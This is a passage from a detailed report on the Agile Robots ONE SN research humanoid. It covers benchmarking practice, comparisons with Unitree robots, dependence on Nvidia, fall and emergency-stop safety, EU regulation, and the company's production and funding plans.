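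To check the ranking, evaluators ran all seven policies on all the tasks, for a total of 4,284 runs. The RoboArena ranking matched these results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check favours RoboArena somewhat because it uses the same tasks as the ranking. Still, it suggests that varied tasks can matter more than strict standardisation when a policy is meant to handle many situations.

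Atreya and colleagues point out that RoboArena is a poor way to study a single factor, such as the camera angle, because everything else changes too. RoboArena also ran the policies on remote servers. The delay hardly mattered for an arm at a table, but a humanoid that has to keep its balance would need at least its fast controllers on board.

For *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark on a group of low-cost arms, the researchers fixed the cameras rigidly and published their software in a form that others can run exactly. But each task ran on only one work cell, so they could not tell whether another copy of the cell would give the same result. Some objects, including an eye-drops carton, also wore out during the tests. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends matching the starting positions by laying a reference picture over the live camera image. In its example, an evaluator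 who had no part in the training tested each of two policies 20 times without knowing which was which.

Laboratories can share common software instead of common hardware. *XPolicyLab* (2026) provides a standard connection between policies and test environments, so researchers can run the same policy in two simulated benchmarks and on real robots with little extra programming. This software costs far less than a humanoid, but it can't separate the quality of a policy from the quality of the robot.

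Testing on only one robot can also make a method look more general than it is. *PhySA* describes a method that reduced rough movement by 59.5 per cent on the standard simulated humanoid. On the G1, even after the researchers corrected the height limit, the reduction was only 1.7 per cent, which could be chance, and a search through 38 other settings didn't help. A result from the ONE SN would therefore be more convincing if someone also confirmed it on a different robot.

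### The Unitree H2 Plus and the G1

Two alternatives to the ONE SN are the H2 Plus, Nvidia's reference humanoid from June, and the smaller Unitree G1, which is already common in research.

| | Agile ONE SN | Unitree H2 Plus | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.4 m | nearly 1.83 m | 1.30 m |
| Weight | 34–43 kg | 68 kg | 35 kg |
| Joints in the body | 31 | 31 | 23 in one research version |
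| Joints per hand | 20 (Wuji) | 22 (Sharpa) | depends on the hand |
| Computer | Jetson Thor | Jetson Thor | depends on the version |
| Price | not in the announcement | not in the announcement | from $16,000 at its 2024 launch |
| Availability | early 2027 | planned for late 2026 | on sale |

The G1's height and weight come from *Let Humanoids Hike! Integrative Skill Development on Complex Trails* (2025). The robot's launch price was for the basic model, and versions that researchers can program cost considerably more.

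The H2 Plus is much stronger than the ONE SN. According to NVIDIA, each arm can carry 7 kilograms continuously and 15 at its peak, and the legs produce up to 360 newton-metres, compared with a maximum of 140 for the ONE SN's joints. The H2 Plus therefore suits research on heavy objects and work at adult height. But it weighs 68 kilograms, so lifting it after a fall requires a hoist, whereas two people can lift a ONE SN back onto its feet.

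Nvidia has also published more about the H2 Plus, whose battery stores 0.972 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours. That implies an average consumption of about 324 watts, of which the Jetson Thor would use 40 per cent at its maximum of 130 watts. The same computer could take a larger share of the power in the smaller ONE SN.

It is unconfirmed whether Unitree has delivered any H2 Plus robots. Nvidia said in June that they would be available in late 2026. Rojas, writing on 5 December, mentions the June unveiling but no deliveries.

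The G1's main advantage is that many people already use it. SONIC and GRAIL, two of the best-documented projects with Nvidia's software, both ran on it, and Nvidia plans to support it with a dedicated GR00T workflow. Unitree shipped roughly 5,500 humanoids of all kinds in 2025, according to *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research* (Jungco, 2026). Laboratories can compare their work with far more published results for the G1 than for the ONE SN.

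But the G1 is less suited to fine hand work. The version in the table has five joints in each arm, one fewer than the six needed to control a hand's position and orientation independently. G1s also vary. Researchers have used them with different hands and computers, and in September Unitree launched the G1+, with changes to its movement, sensors and other features, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026). The ONE SN's fixed configuration avoids this variation as long as Agile Robots doesn't start updating it every year.

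A university should also find out early whether its government or funder restricts purchases of Chinese-made robots, and how the restriction is worded, because that could affect which robots it can buy. A rule based on where a robot's maker is located would affect the H2 Plus and the G1, but perhaps not the ONE SN, because Agile Robots is in Munich. A rule that covers components could affect the ONE SN too, since its hands come from Shenzhen. Jungco reports that Nvidia executives said in June they also planned to work with humanoid makers in the United States, Europe and South Korea, so laboratories subject to strict rules may soon have more options.

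### Dependence on Nvidia

A laboratory that builds its research around the ONE SN depends on Nvidia for the onboard computer, the AI model, the simulator and the runtime. If Nvidia raises its prices or stops supporting a product, the laboratory can't easily switch. Agile Robots has little reason to offer a version with a competitor's computer, especially now that Nvidia owns part of the company. *Unitree, Nvidia expose humanoid robotics' biggest question* (Li, 2026) reports that the H2 Plus prompted a similar debate in China about who controls a robot's body and its AI.

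Much of the software is open, so a laboratory can save a copy, change it and keep using it after Nvidia ends support. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and Unitree release H2 Plus reference design for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that the GR00T platform is modular, so a laboratory can also pick the parts it wants. But most of these programs still run on Nvidia's processors.

| Part | How open it is | Need for Nvidia hardware |
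|---|---|---|
| GR00T 1.7 | open-source model | optimised for it; another processor would take extra work |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | open-source framework | large-scale training uses Nvidia graphics processors |
| Isaac Sim | available on GitHub | needs an Nvidia graphics card |
| Isaac OS | open-source runtime | designed around Nvidia's robot computers |
| Three training workflows | open source | written for Nvidia's DGX Station |
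| URDF robot model | standard text format | none |
| Jetson Thor | proprietary | Nvidia is the only supplier |

Some of these parts depend on other products. Isaac Sim runs on Omniverse, Nvidia's platform for 3D simulation (NVIDIA, 2025). One of the three training workflows uses OpenAI's Astra, a closed model that OpenAI can change or withdraw. A laboratory that published results with it might be unable to repeat its own experiment a few years later.

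The easiest way to depend less on Nvidia is to load the URDF file into another simulator, such as MuJoCo, and train a walking policy there instead of in Isaac Lab. A laboratory could also run its policies on an external computer, as some G1 researchers do, if it accepts a cable or the delay of a wireless link. Replacing the Jetson Thor inside the robot would be much harder, because the drivers and the timing of the whole system depend on it, and the laboratory would have to do the integration work it had paid to avoid.

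Updates cause a problem even for laboratories that are happy with Nvidia, because two ONE SNs with different versions of GR00T are no longer the same platform. GR00T 1.7 already has a successor. Laboratories can freeze their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Tani and colleagues estimate that this keeps software exactly reproducible for five to ten years. Agile Robots and Nvidia could help by publishing a numbered version of the complete configuration for researchers to cite.

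Buyers may also want to ask who will control their data. Nvidia promised that researchers with an H2 Plus would keep control of their robot data, training data and logs, but no such promise appears in the reports on the ONE SN. Those who care most about independence could consider open hardware instead. EconoTimes reported in October that RoboParty had published the hardware files for its RP1 humanoid, though its documentation left some deployment details unresolved.

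### Stanford and ETH Zurich

Neither Stanford University nor ETH Zurich has publicly confirmed an order for the ONE SN. 凤凰网 attributes the statement that they are interested to Nvidia, and EconoTimes attributes it to Agile Robots. 杨 makes the slightly stronger claim that they have expressed an intention to use the robot.

Nvidia was more definite about the H2 Plus, announcing in June that the Stanford Robotics Center, ETH Zurich, the research institute Ai2 and a laboratory at the University of California San Diego "will use" it. Nvidia also quoted researchers from all four, including Steve Cousins, head of the Stanford centre, who praised the chance to create, compare and share robot behaviours on physical hardware. The ONE SN reports contain no comparable statement from either university. Even "will use" doesn't necessarily mean a purchase, because companies often lend or donate equipment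 to well-known laboratories.

Stanford has experience with shared robots through RoboArena, and ETH Zurich through the Duckiebots. If the universities get both of Nvidia's reference humanoids, they could test whether a skill learned on one also works on the other.

### From the laboratory to the industrial Agile ONE

Suppose a university has taught the ONE SN to take metal parts from a tray and load them into a machine, and wants to transfer the skill to the full-size Agile ONE. The simulated machine, the task definition and the recordings would all be useful for the larger robot, but much of what the policy has learned about the ONE SN's body would not.

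The Agile ONE is 24 per cent taller than the ONE SN and between 1.6 and 2 times as heavy. If the two robots have similar proportions, the Agile ONE's shoulders need between 2 and 2.5 times the torque to hold up its arms, because the arms are heavier and longer. It also takes about 11 per cent longer to tip over, since the time a body takes to fall grows with the square root of its height. A balance controller built for the ONE SN would therefore react with the wrong force and timing on the Agile ONE.

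The viewing angle also changes. When a tray is on an ordinary table 60 centimetres in front of the robot, the small robot looks down at it at about 45 degrees and the large one at about 57. A policy trained only on the small robot's view may misjudge the tray's position. The developers could generate new views in simulation, but they would also have to convert the finger movements for Agile Robots' own hand, retrain the whole-body controller and test the robot with the real parts.

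The AI models may be a bigger obstacle, because the industrial robot runs Agile Robots' own model instead of GR00T. A university could share its recordings, but the weights of its post-trained GR00T model wouldn't work in a different network. Agile Robots could avoid this problem by also running GR00T on the industrial robot, but it has not announced that.

Sexton, a company representative, told The Robot Report in 2025 that customers who collect enough high-quality data with the Agile ONE could train their own AI agents. A car maker might then start with a university's recordings and add its own from the factory. None of the launch reports mentions an agreement between laboratories and Agile Robots on sharing data or trained models, so for now a university would have to negotiate one itself.

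## Physical safety, security and the rules that apply

Anyone who tests a new skill on the ONE SN will often stand within its reach. Reuters reports that its small size makes it safer and easier to handle than a full-size humanoid. Neither company has published a safety test that supports this claim, but readers can check part of it with simple physics.

A standing robot that falls releases an energy of roughly

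*E* = *m* × *g* × *h*,

where *m* is its mass, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. If the ONE SN's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, half its height, the energy is 233 joules at 34 kilograms, 275 at 40 and 295 at 43, the range of the published weights. A 10-kilogram sack dropped from 2.8 metres also hits the floor with 275 joules.

The table compares the ONE SN with three other humanoids. *AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke, 2025) describes the smallest, an open-source research robot designed for one person to operate without a gantry, the frame that catches a robot when it falls. The figures for the standard Unitree H2 come from 凤凰网. The centre of mass is again at half the robot's height. The last column assumes that the robot topples stiffly, like a pole, so that its head hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *L* is its height.

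| | Height | Weight | Fall energy | Speed of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILOped | 1.10 m | 14.5 kg | 78 J | 5.7 m/s |
| Agile ONE SN | 1.40 m | 34–43 kg | 233–295 J | 6.4 m/s |
| Industrial Agile ONE | 1.74 m | 69 kg | 589 J | 7.2 m/s |
| Unitree H2 | about 1.8 m | about 70 kg | 618 J | 7.3 m/s |

A falling full-size Agile ONE therefore releases two to two and a half times as much energy as the small robot. Most of the difference comes from its weight, since the small robot's head hits the floor only about 10 per cent more slowly, at 23 kilometres an hour. The real energy is somewhat lower for all four robots, because a robot's centre of mass is still about 10 centimetres above the floor when it is lying down, and its joints absorb part of the impact.

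The ONE SN is safer in a fall than a full-size humanoid, but it can still cause harm. It is two to three times as heavy as AGILOped. A laboratory will probably want to keep it on a gantry, as researchers did with the similarly heavy G1.

A robot can also injure people while it stays upright, and fall energy doesn't measure that risk. The ONE SN's strongest joint produces up to 140 newton-metres of torque. If that joint is the knee, it could squeeze a finger caught 5 centimetres from its axis with a force of 140 / 0.05 = 2,800 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robot arms that work beside people, limits sustained force on a hand to 140 newtons. Software can limit the torque, but the companies have not published any limits.

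Fast arms are another hazard. A hand 0.6 metres from a shoulder that turns at 5 radians per second moves at 3 metres per second. With 2 kilograms of moving mass, it carries only 9 joules, but the tip of a screwdriver would concentrate that energy on a few square millimetres. The robot's small size doesn't reduce this hazard, because its shoulders are at about the height of a seated person's face.

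### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

The emergency button on a factory arm usually cuts power to the motors. Brakes then lock the joints, and the bolted base keeps the arm from tipping over. A walking robot has no bolted base, and its motors constantly correct its balance. During a step, its centre of mass is often not above the foot on the ground, so it could fall over even if brakes locked every joint.

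A fall would leave little time to react. If the ONE SN's joints went limp, its body could drop 0.6 metres in as little as 0.35 seconds. If they locked while the robot was leaning 5 degrees, it would take about 1.1 seconds to hit the floor. Amit Goel, a senior director of product management at Nvidia, told Quartz (2026) that coming to a stop is "not enough for a humanoid robot".

One alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot moves into a stable position before switching off its motors. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 looks for people and, depending on the situation, avoids them, stops or sits down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). This approach is compatible with EU machinery law, which requires an emergency stop to end the danger quickly without creating additional risks.

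Safety engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, the person covers 3.2 metres before it finishes. A toppling ONE SN with its arms stretched overhead could reach about 1.75 metres from its feet, so it would have to detect the person about 5 metres away. In a small laboratory, people would often be closer than that, and the robot would have to kneel for much of the day.

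Instead of kneeling, the robot could freeze its arms and keep balancing. This is faster, but it fails if the fault is in the balance controller or the battery, and then kneeling may fail too. A gantry works in all these cases because it holds the robot up when the power goes off. Agile Robots has not said what the ONE SN's emergency stop does.

Distance is the simplest protection. Unitree tells users of its H2-X, a humanoid for security and rescue work, to stay at least 2 to 3 metres away, 凤凰网 reports. On 22 October, one day after the model's launch, an H2-X in Hangzhou lost its balance after a sideways flip and its lower leg came off. Unitree had not commented three days later, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Neither report mentions injuries. Few laboratories are likely to have a ONE SN do flips, but the accident shows that a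 fall can also break off heavy parts.

### A safety standard still in draft

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply in industry.

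The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation, which is an early stage. Novanta, a company in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. On that schedule, the standard would appear in mid-2028, more than a year after the ONE SN. A second part, on integrating such robots into particular applications, will follow separately. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, that work on a European version began on 9 January 2026.

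The standard may not apply to a research robot. The draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments, but it defines an industrial environment as a workplace that the public cannot freely enter, and a locked university laboratory fits that description. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A ONE SN would meet that condition while someone steers it to record demonstrations, but not when it walks on its own.

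The question matters for much of the industry because research and education, performances, government data collection and similar uses accounted for 69 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited by 凤凰网.

### How Halos works

Nvidia adapted Halos from its safety system for self-driving cars. Halos can protect people using the robot's own sensors, which Nvidia's *Robotics Safety* calls "inside-out", or using cameras in the room, which it calls "outside-in". Nvidia has published an open-source blueprint for the outside-in version.

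Suppose a laboratory has cameras on the ceiling and a marked zone around its ONE SN. According to NVIDIA, software first detects people and robots in the camera images, tracks their positions and speeds, and reports events such as a person stepping into the zone. A second program checks whether the images are still reliable. If someone blocks a camera or makes the room darker than in the AI model's training images, this program raises an alert. A third program combines the events from all the cameras and discards any that are too old or too uncertain.

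The last program decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or, if the area is clear, temporarily switch off some of the robot's own safety limits so that it can work faster. It follows a fixed set of states and rules, which engineers can check one by one, unlike the millions of parameters in a neural network. After an alert about the images, it switches the robot's own safety functions back on. The ONE SN would therefore need good safety functions of its own, and the companies have not described any.

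This last program runs on the Functional Safety Island, a separate part of Nvidia's IGX Thor computer. The island has its own power, clock and connections, and can keep working if the main processor crashes. Nvidia rates it as capable of SIL 3, a level that allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of continuous operation. The rating for this component does not cover a whole robot.

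The ONE SN has a Jetson Thor instead. Both computers have the same advertised speed and memory, so the relevant difference is the IGX Thor's safety hardware. 杨 also reports that Halos relies on the IGX Thor. Agile Robots and Nvidia have not explained how they would address this difference. They could replace the Jetson Thor or add a second computer for safety. A laboratory could also put an IGX Thor in a cabinet and have it send stop signals to the robot, but the robot would then need to respond safely to those signals and to a lost connection.

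The planned link between the ONE SN and Halos was unfinished at launch, according to 凤凰网, and neither company had announced its completion by early December. NVIDIA offers two parts of Halos, the core software for the IGX Thor and the outside-in blueprint, only as early-access versions.

Building Halos into the ONE SN would not certify the robot either. Nvidia's inspection laboratory checks how a manufacturer has integrated Halos, and an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland then decides on certification. TÜV Rheinland has already inspected a concept for a forklift that loads trailers. Unlike a forklift, a humanoid also has to keep its balance when it stops for an approaching worker.

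### What tests of a learned policy can prove

A conventional safety program may have a few dozen rules, and engineers can test each one. A learned policy such as GR00T responds to camera images, which can vary almost endlessly, so tests cover only the situations that someone has tried. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker, similarly contrasts a machine that is "clever on average" with one that is "safe in the worst case".

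Even many successful tests prove less than they seem to. If a robot completes *n* independent attempts without an accident, the true accident rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about

3 / *n*.

Even if the robot safely hands someone a cup 1,000 times, it might still hurt a person once in every 333 attempts. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a laboratory would need three million attempts without an injury. At one attempt every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, that would take more than four years, and any update to the policy would restart the count.

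The calculation also assumes that later situations resemble the tests. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues made small changes to simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, such as moving the camera or starting the robot in a different pose. Success rates fell from 95 per cent to below 30. The study measured failed tasks, not injuries, but a robot that misjudges the position of a cup may do the same with a person's hand.

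Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing said at the Hangzhou conference that a robot may not carry out a command correctly even when the model gives the right one, especially when the robot touches something, 凤凰网 reports. He said this is because both its sensors and its motors can be slightly off.

A laboratory should therefore not rely on GR00T to protect people. It can run a simpler program between GR00T and the motors to limit speed and force, whatever GR00T commands, and test those few limits thoroughly. The limits won't make the robot skilful or prevent every fall, but capping a hand's speed at, for example, 0.25 metres per second would prevent it from striking someone at 3 metres per second.

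### Security

A cyberattack can also make a robot dangerous. An intruder who got in through the ONE SN's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection could spy on the laboratory, alter its training data or take control of the robot, which weighs as much as a child.

In 2025, security researchers reported flaws in several Unitree robots, including the G1, a research humanoid, that could let an outsider take control. Researchers also found that the G1 sent data about itself to outside servers without telling its user. These findings don't show that the ONE SN has similar flaws, but nobody outside the companies has yet been able to buy one and check.

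*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with security, standards or social questions. To improve security, a laboratory can keep the robot on a separate network, turn off radio connections it doesn't need and ask Agile Robots how long it will supply security updates. The emergency stop should work without the network.

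### EU law and its research exemptions

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as AIPlusInfo notes. The first ONE SNs could reach customers before or after that date. Under both laws, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, document how it has reduced them and put a CE mark on the robot.

Both laws exempt machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". Under the European Commission's guide to the old directive, this covers only equipment built for a particular research project that goes out of use when the project ends. The ONE SN almost certainly does not qualify, because Agile Robots builds it in series and sells it for years of general research.

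Under the new regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot, including a laboratory, also takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. Post-training GR00T is probably not a substantial modification, since Agile Robots sells the robot for that purpose. Replacing the whole-body controller could be one, because the new controller might make the robot fall more often. Clear instructions from Agile Robots about which changes are permitted would help laboratories.

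The AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. GR00T doesn't fit this exemption well, because companies also use it commercially. A separate exemption covers research and testing before an AI system goes on the market, which allows a university to develop a new grasping skill. That exemption ends when the university sells the skill, and it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as in a working factory.

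Where the AI Act applies, its strictest rules for machinery depend on what the AI does. In the version adopted in 2024, an AI system in a machine is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. A model that detects people and triggers the emergency stop could qualify, while one that decides how to grip a cup normally would not. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but whether this includes a network that no longer learns after delivery is debatable. The AI Act's high-risk rules for machinery were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

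The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, has no general exemption for research equipment. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027 and apply to each robot sold from then on. They won't apply to a ONE SN sold in early 2027 unless someone later modifies it substantially. EU radio rules already set some security requirements for internet-connected devices, but a buyer who waits until the end of 2027 would get stronger protection, normally including at least five years of security updates.

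## The plan to build 1,000 to 2,000 robots, its costs and its financing

On 21 October, Agile Robots chief executive Zhaopeng Chen told Reuters that production of the ONE S and ONE SN would begin by the end of 2026, and that the company expected to make 1,000 to 2,000 of these small humanoids in 2027. That range refers to planned production rather than orders, and Reuters does not say how many of the robots would be SNs.

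The split between the two models is hard to guess because Agile Robots wants to sell both to the same buyers. *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) describes the ONE S, like the ONE SN, as a reference platform for research laboratories, universities and developers. A group that studies walking has little use for the ONE SN's two 20-joint hands and may well choose the ONE S.

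By early December, neither Agile Robots nor Nvidia had announced a price, a firm order or the start of production, or named the factory. The obvious candidate is the site that Agile Robots opened in early 2026 in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots Raises $500 Million at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) gives its capacity as up to 10,000 legged and wheeled humanoids a year. Building 2,000 small robots would take a fifth of that annual capacity. Actual output also depends on workers, parts and orders, and the company has not reported how many robots the site has produced or shipped.

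In *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the company expects to make around 2,000 humanoids in 2026 and could double or triple its output in 2027, to between 4,000 and 6,000. This larger forecast probably covers all of the company's humanoids, while Chen's covers only the small ones. If both are right, the small robots will make up between a sixth and a half of the 2027 total. The 2026 figure is ambitious because it requires an average of eight robots per working day from a factory that opened that year.

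### Parts for up to 2,000 robots

The table shows the main parts that Agile Robots would need if every robot were an SN, with one motor for each joint.

| Part | Per robot | 1,000 robots | 2,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor computer | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| WUJI Hand 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Joints in the body | 31 | 31,000 | 62,000 |
| Joints in the hands | 40 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

With 250 working days in the year, the company would have to finish 4 to 8 robots a day. On a single eight-hour shift, that means one body joint every two to four minutes. New production lines start slowly, so the rate would have to be higher by the end of the year. If output rose steadily from zero in January, it would have to reach 8 to 16 robots a day in December. Because people do the final assembly, a faster rate would require more trained workers.

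The number of joints also makes quality control harder, because one bad joint can hold up a whole robot. If one joint in a hundred is faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that all 71 joints in a robot work is

0.99⁷¹ ≈ 0.49.

About half of the robots would then need a repair before delivery. If only one joint in a thousand were faulty, 7 per cent of the robots would need one. The company can find many of these faults by testing joints before assembly, but the tests also take time.

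The hands are probably the hardest part to obtain. Only Wuji makes them, the Hand 2 is a new model, and each one contains 20 small motors. Laboratories will also want spares. If every robot wore out one pair in its first year, demand would double to between 4,000 and 8,000 hands. Agile Robots makes its own hands, but using those instead would change the robot's fixed configuration, which is much of its appeal to researchers. If half of the robots turn out to be plain ONE S models without Wuji hands, half as many hands will be needed.

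The body joints should be easier. Citing the company's website, 智东西 reports that Agile Robots develops its own motors, gearboxes and sensors. The article doesn't mention whether the ONE SN uses them or how many the company can make.

Nvidia is the only supplier of the computer, but already makes it for many robot companies. In 2025 the T5000, the version of the Jetson Thor for finished products, had a list price of $2,999. At that price, the computers would cost about $3 million for 1,000 robots and $6 million for 2,000. The developer kit started at $3,499 (NVIDIA, 2025), which would raise those totals to about $3.5 million and $7 million. Prices may have changed since then, and a close partner may pay less than the list price. Even if the T5000's price doubled, the computers for 2,000 robots would cost only about $12 million.

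Neither company has published the cost of the other parts. As a rough guess, suppose that a body joint costs $300 and a hand $5,000. The joints, hands and computer for one robot would then come to

31 × $300 + 2 × $5,000 + $2,999 ≈ $22,300.

Building 2,000 robots would cost about $45 million, not counting batteries, cameras, frames or wages. The computers would account for only 13 per cent of that. Even if the joints and hands cost twice as much as guessed, the total would be under $90 million, which a company that has just raised $500 million can afford.

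### Output at other makers

AgiBot, a Chinese company, delivered its 20,000th humanoid on 24 September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026) gives the company's own production figures. AgiBot built six prototypes in 2023 and started volume production in August 2024. It reached 1,000 robots in January 2025, 5,000 at the end of that year, 10,000 in March 2026 and 15,000 in June. Jungco's *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* (2026) also reports the 15,000 figure.

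Judging by these dates, AgiBot built an average of about 360 robots a month during 2025 and about 1,700 a month in 2026. At the 2026 rate, it would need two and a half to five weeks to build as many robots as Agile Robots plans to build in a year. The rate rose steeply at the turn of the year and has stayed roughly level since the spring.

AgiBot's early months are a better comparison for a company just starting out. It made its first 1,000 robots within about five months of beginning volume production, and another 4,000 by the end of the following year. Chen's target is therefore well within what a humanoid maker has already done. But AgiBot works in China, close to many suppliers of motors and gearboxes. Le Fil Robotique also cautions that the company hasn't disclosed how many of its robots are in continuous use or how often people steer them remotely. More than 300 of AgiBot's robots work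 in one theme park.

Agile Robots plans to build 1,000 to 2,000 small robots, equal to 18 to 36 per cent of the roughly 5,500 humanoids that Unitree shipped in 2025, Unitree's latest full-year figure.

European makers have published large targets but few production figures. Reuters lists the German companies NEURA and RobCo and the British company Humanoid among Agile Robots' rivals. NEURA Robotics announced a funding round of up to $1.4 billion in June and wants to expand production to several million robots by 2030. Building even two million by the end of 2030 would take an average of about 1,800 per working day, compared with four to eight under Agile Robots' plan. Le Fil Robotique writes that most of AgiBot's Western competitors are still building pilot series.

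Other companies' experience with humanoids gives reason for some scepticism about the plan. Elon Musk told Tesla's employees in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year, and Tesla fell far short. SoftBank, which now backs Agile Robots, unveiled the humanoid Pepper in 2014 and halted production in 2020, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank is reportedly in early talks to back an $800m Agile*. Pepper did reach volume production, so being able to build robots in volume doesn't guarantee lasting sales.

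Agile Robots itself has a short record. It seems to have kept to its plan to start series production of the full-size Agile ONE in 2026. But according to Particle News' *Agile Robots sets early 2026 start for Agile One humanoid production*, it had disclosed no planned volume, and series production can mean ten robots a month or several hundred. Its figure of 20,000 installed systems is also a poor guide to its record with humanoids. A company profile by the research firm Sacra reports that this total roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, partly because of the wheeled transport robots that Agile Robots' subsidiary idealworks runs in BMW's plants.

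### Research demand

No one has published a count of the humanoids that laboratories buy, but Unitree's shipments allow a rough estimate. If half of the 5,500 humanoids it shipped in 2025 went to research, laboratories bought about 2,750 of them. Agile Robots' planned 1,000 to 2,000 robots would equal 36 to 73 per cent of that number, or 18 to 36 per cent if research demand doubles by 2027. Either would be a large share for a newcomer, especially if its robot costs much more than the basic Unitree G1.

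IDC's category of research, performances and similar uses accounts for 69 per cent of humanoid shipments, but it is much wider than the market for the ONE SN. A theme park that wants dancing robots, for example, doesn't need WUJI hands or a preinstalled GR00T model.

If each laboratory bought two robots, Agile Robots would need 500 to 1,000 laboratories as customers in a single year to sell all the robots it plans to build. Few universities can pay for a humanoid from their ordinary budget, and a grant application can take most of a year. Corporate laboratories can decide faster, and one company that wants to collect training data might order a hundred robots at once.

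Agile Robots could also keep some of the robots to collect training data. Christa (2026), in *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen*, visited the company's Munich headquarters, its Robot Academy and its factory in Fürstenfeldbruck, and found that training data was the main bottleneck, even more than the AI models. If 1,000 robots each recorded 100 hours in a year, they would produce 100,000 hours, more than four times the 23,500 hours of remotely steered recordings that Nvidia used for GR00T 2. The robots the company kept would count towards Chen's production target but would bring in no sales.

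Stanciuc similarly says that data from the robots in universities could improve the machines' performance and make them easier to retrain. This could justify a low price, even selling the robot at cost, but only if laboratories agreed to share their recordings and these helped improve the industrial Agile ONE.

### The $500 million round

Agile Robots (2026) announced on 12 November that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion. SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company, led the round, and Nvidia, Hitachi and the investment firm T.Capital took part. The round brought the company's total funding to about $2 billion.

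In 2021, SoftBank led a $220 million funding round that valued Agile Robots at about $1 billion, according to Sacra. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has since made robotics central to the group's AI strategy, but Stanciuc reports that Chinese regulators blocked SoftBank's plan to buy the robotics business of the Swiss group ABB for $5.4 billion. The wider market has also helped, with investment in robotics and physical AI reaching $27.6 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, according to PitchBook data reported by The Next Web.

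The round was smaller than the company may have hoped. In June, Bloomberg reported early talks about $800 million. According to Newsquawk's summary of that report, *SoftBank (9984 JT/SFTBY) is in early talks to back an USD 800mln*, SoftBank was considering more than $300 million. The investors have not disclosed how much each paid. The valuation still put Agile Robots ahead of NEURA, which was worth roughly $7 billion in June, and Agile Robots now claims to be the most valuable privately held robotics company in Europe.

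If the $8.5 billion includes the new money, all the investors in this round together bought

500 / 8,500 ≈ 5.9 per cent

of the company. A lead investor usually contributes the most, so Nvidia probably paid less than $250 million and acquired less than 3 per cent.

Investors paid a high price relative to sales. Sacra estimates that revenue rose from $215 million in 2024 to $339 million in 2025, and reports that the company expects roughly $690 million in 2026. The valuation is therefore about 25 times 2025 revenue and 12 times the 2026 forecast. Some of the expected growth comes from Agile Robots' acquisition of Thyssenkrupp's automation business in April 2026, so the older business is growing more slowly than the forecast doubling of revenue suggests.

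Sacra puts Agile Robots' research and development spending at about 83 million euros, or 42 per cent of its revenue of 199 million, and says that management expects a profit in 2028 or 2029. The new funding, about 450 million euros according to the German news agency dpa, would cover more than five years of development at that rate. But the company now has more than 2,000 developers, so its current spending is probably much higher.

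Small research robots will contribute little to these sums. Sales of 2,000 robots would bring in $32 million at the G1's starting price of $16,000, or $100 million (about 14 per cent of the revenue expected for 2026) at $50,000 each. The valuation makes sense only if Agile Robots sells many more robots to factories, and the ONE SN matters to the company mainly as a source of skills, data and future customers.

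Agile Robots wants to use the money to expand in the United States, develop new applications, enter other markets and increase its manufacturing capacity, possibly also in Germany. EconoTimes notes that the company gave no breakdown by project or location, so the share for the small humanoids is unknown. According to Stanciuc, Chen also told the New York Times that the round put the company in a stronger position to consider going public. Outsiders would learn more from a listing, because the prospectus would normally have to include audited accounts and might show how many humanoids the company has sold.

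### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

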